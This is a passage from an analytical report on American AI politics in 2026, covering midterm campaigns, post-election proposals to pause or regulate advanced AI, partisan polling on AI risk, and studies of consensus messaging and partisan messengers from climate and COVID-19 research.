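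A smaller group of Democrats campaigned on advanced AI itself. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that before election day Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called AI the most important issue. He wanted a new cabinet-level agency and a ban on superintelligence, but he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after emphasising his work on the state's AI law.

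It is hard to say how many votes this moved. The best evidence of a large effect may come from New Jersey's 2nd district, where Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had supported a disputed local data centre, lost by three points after winning by 17 in 2024. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* quotes a local organiser who saw "Republicans for Mullock" signs supporting Van Drew's Democratic opponent.

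But Democrats also made large gains in places without such a dispute. *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, gives more weight to petrol prices, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and fatigue with Trump. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it had counted were AI boosters. This would suggest a link between boosting AI and losing only if Republicans who won were less likely to be boosters, and Newsweek did not report how many of the winners were.

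### Since the election

Some Democrats took the result as a mandate to stop frontier development. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote the next day that the party's priorities should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed this with a "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

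In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. His bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison.

Democratic leaders have committed to much less. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one because they would lose influence. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has not said whether he supports a joint committee. Rogé Karma wrote in *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Hot Air, that Democrats "don't even agree on what problems need to be solved".

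Democrats will also need Republican votes. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override Trump. Sanders hopes an override won't be needed. He told NPR in an interview that Trump might still be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

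Some Republicans have shifted on AI since their defeat. Hawley endorsed a nationwide moratorium on data centres, becoming the highest-ranking Republican to do so, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser said the party should distance itself from Musk, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Al Bayan reported. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026).

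The parties have meanwhile moved closer together on chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both want to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House have launched an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

Trump has continued to combine enthusiasm for AI with limited oversight. After the election, he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". On November 20, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, but also said, without giving details, that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced that the companies in the September accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum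 internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Evidence, danger or policy

The table applies the three claims about acceleration to some of the most prominent politicians.

| | AI progress is accelerating | The acceleration is dangerous | Government should slow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | Celebrates rapid progress | Calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but accepts audits and talks with China | No |
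| Vance | Little said | Accepts security risks, but distrusts the companies' motives | Wary of rules that companies request |
| Johnson | Little said | Accepts that AI is "serious" | No, though companies may slow themselves |
| Hawley | Little said | Wants the government to examine models before release | Yes, at least by halting data centres |
| Jeffries | Little said | Yes | Yes, in line with some industry leaders |
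| Sanders | Yes, at a pace "once thought unimaginable" | Yes | Yes, with a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Party leaders disagree most clearly about AI policy. They also disagree about how dangerous AI is, but that disagreement is about the most extreme outcomes and is sharpest between Trump and the Democrats. Bessent's warning to the banks shows that members of the administration can take a specific danger seriously while Trump dismisses a general one.

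Party leaders have not yet divided over the evidence of acceleration. In his posts, Trump criticized predictions of disaster and the people making them, not measurements of how fast AI is improving. He has reason not to dispute those measurements, because rapid progress at American companies supports his claim to be winning. Sanders comes closest to taking a position on the evidence, but he described how fast AI is advancing and did not say that AI is causing the advance.

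This may not last, because Amodei presented acceleration as a reason for alarm. Voters who think the alarm is a hoax, or a trick by companies seeking favourable rules, may also doubt the acceleration. Trump's attacks on Amodei could have that effect even if he never mentions Anthropic's figures.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, could force politicians to address the evidence more directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her changes would also let states keep stricter AI laws. Obernolte has not signed on to them, and she may go ahead without him. The proposal to make companies disclose evidence of acceleration would then come from one party, even if Obernolte's objection was to the provision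 on state laws.

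## What American polls show about AI beliefs by party

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. The parties were equally worried in 2025, and by October 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried. Majorities of both still want the government to regulate AI more. Pollsters have asked about jobs, extinction, data centres and trust in politicians, but not about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

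### How Democrats became the more worried party

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Their answers are the best record of how the parties' views have changed. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. That gap had disappeared by June 2025, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

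The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI hardly changed between 2023 (52%) and 2025 (50%). Since the 15-point gap between the parties closed over the same period, Republicans must have become less concerned and Democrats more. Donald Trump returned to office between the two surveys and embraced the AI industry, which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. Pew's figures fit that explanation but can't rule out others.

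Beliefs about catastrophe seem to have followed the same course. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) found that people who voted for Trump in 2020 were more likely than Biden voters to think AI could threaten humanity. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found Democrats slightly more likely to think so. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost no party difference over AI's risk to society in October 2025.

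Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all the 2026 polls in the table below. The 2026 figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), Axios, The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The last four rows concern policy, and three of them draw on ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, *Trump and AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A minus sign in the last column means that more Republicans than Democrats agreed.

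| Date | Poll and sample | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Pew, adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | | | About −15 |
| 2023 | Pew, adults | Same question | | | About −15 |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, adults by 2020 vote | AI could threaten humanity | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| April 2025 | UMass, adults | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
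| June 2025 | Pew, adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| October 7–16, 2025 | Wisconsin, 2,519 adults | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| February 17–March 20, 2026 | Annenberg, 1,330 adult citizens | AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| May 2026 | Axios Harris, adults | AI will harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 |
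| June 3–8, 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,531 adults | Worried about AI taking a job in their household | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AP-NORC, adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| October 9–13, 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| October 9–13, 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, adults | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
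| April 2025 | UMass, adults | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| February 17–March 20, 2026 | Annenberg, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| September 15–16, 2026 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| September 30–October 5, 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |

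Some of the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance. Ipsos (2026) gives margins of error of 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans in its large June survey, so the margin on the gap between them is a little under 4 points. In a survey of 1,000 people with 350 from each party, it would be about 7 points. The consistent direction of the 2026 results is therefore better evidence than any single small gap.

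### Why different questions cannot show a change

The party gap over AI's threat to humanity probably reversed direction after 2023, since Pew's repeated question moved the same way. But the sizes of the gaps in the table (−10 in 2023, 7 in 2025 and 16 in 2026) aren't comparable, because each pollster asked a different question.

Four questions from 2026 show how much wording matters:

- 27% of registered voters said it was likely that AI would make humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
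- 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll.
- 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk.
- 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The last survey's figure was almost three times the first's mainly because the questions differed, not because Americans grew that much more fearful in about five months. People can be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility without thinking it likely.

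Wording also changes the partisan gap, even when opinions stay the same. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, and Democrats are on average 0.4 standard deviations more worried. If half of all respondents are worried enough to agree with a mild statement, 58% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans will agree, a gap of 16 points. If only the most worried 7% or so agree with a much stronger statement, about 10% of Democrats and 4.5% of Republicans will agree, a gap of about 5 points.

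Polls on which party voters trust with AI have produced even more confusing results. On September 15, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. Differences in whom the pollsters reached or how they asked are a far more likely explanation than a swing towards the Democrats in that week.

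Poll results also depend on the options offered. When Fox News (2026) had voters choose a party in April, 51% chose Democrats and 46% Republicans. In September, AP-NORC let people reject both, and 39% did, while 23% preferred Democrats and 21% Republicans. So neither party has a clear lead in trust on AI, even though Democrats have become more worried about it than Republicans.

### Did Trump's posts change opinion?

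Trump called predictions of an AI catastrophe a hoax on September 14, 2026. If his supporters adopted his view, Republicans should have become less worried, while Democrats stayed as worried as before or became more so. Only poll questions asked in the same words before and after that date can test this.

On the Reuters/Ipsos question about the future of humankind, 62% agreed in early October, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Reuters makes that comparison for voters as a whole, so opposite shifts in the two parties could have cancelled out. The party figures from both surveys would show whether they did, though events other than Trump's posts could also explain any shift over those 14 months.

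Quinnipiac measured change over a shorter period. In late September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This figure also combines all parties.

Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, does have repeated figures for Republicans. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) gives the share with a favourable or unfavourable view of AI:

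| | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 1–5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans: favourable | 55% | 47% | 54% |
| Republicans: unfavourable | 38% | 48% | 39% |
| All: favourable | 49% | 42% | 46% |
| All: unfavourable | | 51% | 45% |

Republicans warmed to AI between September and October, as the theory predicts, but other Americans seem to have done so too. Net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) rose by 10 points among all respondents and by 16 among Republicans. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, it must have risen by about 6 points among everyone else, which would make the overall change mostly a general shift.

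The posts may not have caused even the extra Republican movement. Republicans only returned to about where they had been in December, so September may have been a temporary low or an unusual sample. With around 400 Republicans in each survey, chance alone could produce a 7-point change in the favourable share about one time in 20. Navigator's October report gives only the month of the previous survey, which may have taken place before or after the posts. Trump also signed his accord with AI companies on September 29, two days before the October interviews began, which may have reassured some Republicans.

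Interviews for *Trump and AI* began the day after the posts. Among Republican likely voters, 73% put safety first and 18% chose innovation. While 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. No earlier survey used the same question, so these results can't show whether the posts had changed anyone's mind. They do show that most Republicans had not adopted the view that safety should come second, and that many had yet to connect AI with their opinion of Trump.

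The repeated questions therefore provide no good evidence that the posts changed beliefs about danger, but they can't rule out a moderate effect among Republicans. The last of these polls ended only a month after the posts, which may have been too early to detect a change. The parties divided over COVID-19 within about two months of the first disagreement among leaders.

### Shared wishes and divided fears

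The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll asked the same people about several risks, which makes it easier to see where the parties differ. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and of AI eliminating many jobs. Among Democrats, 68% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions, compared with 55% of Republicans. The widest gap was over economic inequality, where 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk.

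That 30-point gap over inequality is nearly twice the gap over extinction. Democrats and Republicans were arguing about inequality long before AI, and many people may have answered according to that older dispute. The parties have no similarly familiar argument about extinction, but their answers still differed by 16 points. Most people in both parties did not call the risk of extinction high.

The parties agree much more on what they want from government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to value economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to value limiting environmental harm.

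The parties agree on regulating AI only in the sense that majorities of both support it. ScienceBlog writes that the partisan gap on regulation "shrinks to almost nothing" in Annenberg's survey, but the figures it reports, 77% and 53%, are 24 points apart, a wider gap than the one over extinction. The parties differ about as much over regulation as over danger, though overall support for regulation is higher than overall belief in the danger.

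Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap between the parties in support for regulation, but party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, age, race, education, sex and income. Adjusting for ideology removes part of the difference between the parties, as in the Canadian study of COVID-19, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds.

The parties also differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 research, only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate it effectively, compared with 54% of Republicans. Democrats were more eager for rules but had less faith in the administration that would write them. For the European Union, the figures were 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans.

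Data centres divide the parties more than regulation does, at least in Georgia. Among likely voters in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies, while 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres for AI. The poll came after months of campaigning on the subject.

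### Party compared with age, sex and AI use

Age predicted worry about AI better than party did in two polls from before the summer of 2026, but party was the better predictor in the autumn polls.

| Poll | Measure of worry | Democrats minus Republicans | Youngest minus oldest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 | Very or extremely risky for society | 2 points | 13 points |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Negative effect on the country | 7 points | 21 points |
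| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Developing too fast | 22 points | 10 points |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Bad for society | 16 points | 12 points |

(The youngest group is people under 30, or under 26 in the Wisconsin survey. The oldest is people over 60 or 65, except in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, where it is everyone aged 40 and above.)

The questions differ from row to row, so no single column shows a trend. But each row compares party and age using the same question and the same people, so an unusually strong or mild question would affect both gaps. The change in which gap is larger is therefore more informative than the growth in the party gap alone. Still, party may matter more for opinions about pace than about risk.

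Young people lean Democratic, so the party gap may partly reflect age, and the age gap may partly reflect party. Separating the two would require comparing young Republicans with both older Republicans and young Democrats. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. If young people became more pessimistic about AI because they feared for entry-level jobs, average pessimism among Democrats would rise even if no one had followed a party leader.

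In Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 57% of men had a favourable view of AI, compared with 41% of women. Republicans were also more favourable than Democrats, though Navigator described the partisan divide as smaller than on most issues. In the Wisconsin survey, women were 6 points more likely than men to call AI very or extremely risky for society, a larger difference than the one between the parties.

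People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. Annenberg found that 34% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. The first explanation fits young adults poorly, since many of them use AI often and they are the most pessimistic age group.

### Beliefs about winners and losers

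Two parties can be equally worried about AI for different reasons. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues looked for such differences in a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Their paper in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, argues that AI's political future depends on whom people expect it to help and harm.

Respondents answered questions about what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. A statistical method called latent class analysis then grouped respondents by their pattern of answers instead of by age, income or party. Someone who expects lower prices and better tools for workers is in a different class from someone who expects companies to replace staff and keep the savings.

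The method sorted people into four classes. Those in the classes that saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay job losses, such as restrictions on businesses. More optimistic people preferred policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining. Class membership also correlated with existing party preferences, so the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

PsyPost adds that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views when they apply old political ideas to a new technology. A single survey can't show whether the leaders' views came first. People who already distrusted large companies may have chosen both their party and their view of AI for that reason. The study is good evidence that voters hold views politicians can appeal to, but it concerns the economy, and someone could expect AI to replace millions of workers without thinking that AI is speeding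 up its own development.

Views on AI are less partisan outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 to test what predicted support for regulating AI. Support rose with age, education and income, but did not vary significantly with left-right ideology or trust in government. Ideology also did not affect respondents' choices between pairs of hypothetical proposals.

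This suggests that people's political leanings do not automatically determine how they want AI governed. However, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* combines the seven countries in these tests, so the average could hide a division within one country. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and Brazil, and neither is the same as belonging to an American party.

### The belief that pollsters have not measured

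None of these polls asked whether AI is speeding up its own development, so nobody knows which party is more likely to say yes, or by how much. The polls also all predate METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the strongest evidence so far, so they can't show how either party responded to it.

The closest question found in a national poll is about surprise. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People can be surprised by the pace without having a view about its cause, and someone who had always expected rapid progress might say AI was developing as expected.

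AP-NORC's question about AI developing "too fast" is even less suitable, because the answer mixes a belief about AI's speed with a judgement of it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that once AI gets going "it progresses fast on its own", but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". She seems closer to believing in acceleration than many people who answer "too fast", but a pollster who used that answer to measure the belief would probably count her as a doubter.

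Trust in AI companies is an indirect clue to what each party believes about acceleration, because most of the evidence comes from those companies. In the Axios Harris rankings, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which has published much more about its own acceleration, had a gap of only 1 point in May 2026, even after its public dispute with the Trump administration. In October, 83% of Americans told Navigator that they were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, so Trump's attack on him had meant little to most voters.

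Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people in both parties may therefore doubt a company's claim that AI is speeding up its research, and the partisan gap could be small because few people believe the claim.

A useful poll would include a question about how much AI is now speeding up the development of new AI systems, with "not at all" and "don't know" among the answers. Separate questions would cover whether that is dangerous and whether the government should slow it. Pollsters would need to start before party leaders take clear positions on the evidence, and keep the wording unchanged afterwards. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the parties split over acceleration after their leaders took positions or had disagreed all along.

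## Messages and messengers that can keep evidence from dividing the public

Most voters have not yet heard from their party leaders whether to believe that AI is speeding up its own development, so how people first present the evidence could still matter. Researchers studying climate change and COVID-19 have tested telling people how many experts agree and choosing speakers whom doubtful listeners already trust. Both approaches have had modest effects, and neither would be easy to use for AI.

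### From what experts think to what the public wants

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of the relevant experts agree on a finding. The best-known example is the statement that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, set out how such a message is meant to work:

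1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. The person becomes more confident that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it.
3. The person worries about it more.
4. The person wants people to do more about it.

They call the estimate of scientific agreement a "gateway belief" because the other changes depend on it. To test the idea, they showed most of 1,104 Americans one of ten versions of the 97% message and gave a control group unrelated news to read. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

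The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. The later steps were much weaker. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change was happening. The message should therefore have raised that belief by about 1.5 points:

12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5

Adding up all the routes through belief and worry in the same way gives only about a half-point increase in support for action.

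Republicans responded to the message more than Democrats did. This counts against the fear that partisans will reject a consensus that threatens their group's position, although Democrats had less room to raise their estimates.

### Do the messages change people's own beliefs?

Kahan, in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), argues that the experiment did not show even these small later effects. The model compared the message and control groups only on the first step. The later steps were correlations between people's answers, which could have arisen without the message. When Kahan compared the two groups directly, he found these differences:

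| Question | Difference between message and control groups | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 12.8 points | Yes |
| Climate change is happening | 1.3 points | No |
| How much of it humans cause | 2.6 points | No |
| Worry about it | 2.5 points | No |
| People should do more about it | 2.5 points | No |

Kahan was right that the original paper should have reported this comparison. But the experiment had 11 groups, with only about 100 people in the control group, so the difference in belief needed to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant. It was too small an experiment to detect or rule out an effect of 1.5 points. Van der Linden's team replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message did influence key beliefs, and supported this with a large replication.

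Kahan also suggested that people might just be repeating the number they had read. After seeing the message, nearly a third of people put scientific agreement at exactly 97%. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that even if every answer at or near 97% was mere repetition, the messages still corrected people's estimates. People who answered 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, which repetition would not explain.

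A much larger experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), has since measured the effects directly by randomly assigning 10,527 people to a control message or one of two consensus messages. The table shows the effect of the usual 97% message in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of the control group that the average person who saw the message would exceed. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

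| Outcome | Effect | Share of control group exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

Kahan's objection therefore holds in a weaker form. Consensus messages mainly change what people think scientists believe. They change people's own beliefs a little, and a single message barely changes their politics.

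However, the messages did not widen the divide. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they started further from the truth. About two-thirds of participants had a university degree, so the samples were not representative, but they were far more varied than those of earlier studies.

The changes may not last. Researchers have detected the effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement days and weeks later. But in an American experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, cited by Kahan, people became more convinced that humans were causing climate change, and by six months later they had returned to their earlier views.

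### A consensus that does not yet exist

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* recommends stressing scientific consensus "when a scientific consensus exists". There is no such consensus on the evidence of AI acceleration. Even Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's faster pace was due to AI.

A large majority of experts may not be enough either. The second message in the 27-country test added that 88% of surveyed climate experts considered climate change a crisis. This had no additional effect on belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. The researchers suggest that 88% may be unconvincing because it leaves too much visible disagreement. Participants had also already guessed 84% on average, so they may have learned little from the message.

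A consensus message can even lower belief if people overestimate how much experts agree. Suppose 60% of AI experts thought that AI was speeding up its own development, but the public guessed 75%. An accurate message would then give people a reason to doubt that AI was having this effect. Predicting the effect of a message would therefore require surveys of both what experts think and what the public believes they think.

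They would also have to settle who counts as an expert. People who distrust AI companies would object to a panel full of their employees, while others would object to leaving out those who have seen the internal data. Reporting each group's answers separately would partly solve this problem. A survey could also ask whether progress has sped up, whether AI is the main cause, and whether the pace has doubled. Experts might agree on the first question well before the others, and a message could then report that agreement without implying agreement on the other two.

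### Messengers from the listener's own side

In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg of Yale University and three colleagues tried to persuade Republicans that climate change was real by showing them online videos of speakers they might identify with. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman, the Republican head of a think tank and an evangelical Christian professor. The general talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes the experiment.

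In two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia, the researchers randomly chose which postal areas would receive the advertisements. After a month, they surveyed 1,600 people. Those in the areas with advertisements had received an average of about seven videos.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global warming is real: no videos | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
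| Global warming is real: videos | 93% | 40% | 53 points |
| Humans are causing it: no videos | 76% | 19% | 57 points |
| Humans are causing it: videos | 85% | 29% | 56 points |

The largest difference was on whether warming would harm future generations. In areas with the videos, 41% of Republicans agreed that it would, compared with 25% in areas without them. The survey included only 540 Republicans, so the 7-point difference on whether warming is real could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the other two differences.

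The videos were aimed at Republicans but seem to have persuaded Democrats about as much, so the partisan gap hardly changed. This is still a good result if the goal is to spread accurate beliefs without dividing people, but it doesn't show that such messengers can close an existing gap. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted.

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican leaders endorse the COVID-19 vaccine reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than a control group's and 7.0% higher than those of participants who saw Democratic leaders endorse it. The Democratic endorsement also made these Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*,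 similarly found that a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine raised intentions among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters.

People do not always do what they tell a survey they will. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured actual vaccinations. In October 2021, they made a 27-second advertisement from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News and showed it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where vaccination was lagging. It appeared 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million people.

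The researchers estimated that the campaign led to 103 more first doses in the average county, or about 104,000 in total. It cost just under $100,000, or about $1 per vaccination. They compare this with a Swedish trial in which paying people to get vaccinated cost $24 per vaccination.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 250 more. Larsen and colleagues tested only for an increase, on the grounds that most unvaccinated people were Republicans, and report a p-value of 0.097. Testing for a decrease as well would give about 0.19. The campaign probably helped, but it might have cost far more than a dollar per vaccination.

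A message about vaccination also has an advantage over one about AI, because it only has to persuade someone for long enough to get the injection. That person stays vaccinated even if the persuasion wears off. A message about AI acceleration would have to keep people persuaded through months of contrary remarks from politicians.

### When endorsements backfire

The strongest evidence against using political messengers comes from *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which reports ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, the researchers asked people whether they would take a future vaccine. Mentioning that Trump endorsed it cut the share who said they probably would by about 9 percentage points. Strong Republicans became more willing to take it, but Democrats became much less willing.

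An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised the share of people willing to be vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. By April 2021, after Trump had begun to criticise him harshly, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped among people who were still unvaccinated. Trump's criticism may not have been the cause, because those people were more resistant than the general public had been in October. In the same experiment, endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each reduced willingness by about 10 points, even though many of the unvaccinated were Democrats.

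Plain information worked better. Some facts had no effect, but the rest shifted opinion in both parties by similar amounts. For example, telling people that the national public health agency recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that policy by 6 points in both parties.

These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones, because the studies whose results favoured Republican messengers tested them on Republicans or in areas that leaned towards Trump, while Baxter-King and colleagues' first experiment included everyone. Timing also matters. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found that Trump's endorsement was not clearly better than the alternatives in a trial from April 2021, when opinions were more settled.

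A partisan messenger is therefore most useful when the audience is mostly from the messenger's own party. YouTube advertisements can be aimed at Fox News viewers, but a president's remarks about AI reach everyone. Suppose 40% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats think AI is speeding up its own development, and a Republican president then endorses the claim. If belief rises by 7 points among Republicans and falls by 10 among Democrats, the figures become 47% and 50%. The partisan gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, but if the parties are the same size, fewer people believe the claim than before.

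On AI, a technical organisation without party ties looks like a safer messenger than a politician. METR suits that role better than Anthropic because it has no product to sell. But Fauci's experience suggests that an expert trusted across both parties can lose that shared trust once a party leader attacks.

### Political messages about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people respond when politicians talk about AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three invented statements by a politician, or none:

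- an optimistic statement that automation and AI would create jobs, with a promise to promote them
- a pessimistic statement that they would destroy jobs, with a promise to protect workers
- a balanced statement that combined both predictions and both promises

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three real Change.org petitions that matched the statements. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with people who read no statement, 64% of whom wanted intervention and 45% of whom were willing to sign.

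| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act on it, which could explain why politicians had said so little about it. This conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce willingness to sign a petition. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed one, and just over half of them chose the balanced petition.

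The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic and pessimistic ones mainly affected people who held the opposite view. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced one. The researchers describe this as a fall in polarization, although polarization rose in some groups, including people over 65 and those whose jobs were most exposed to AI.

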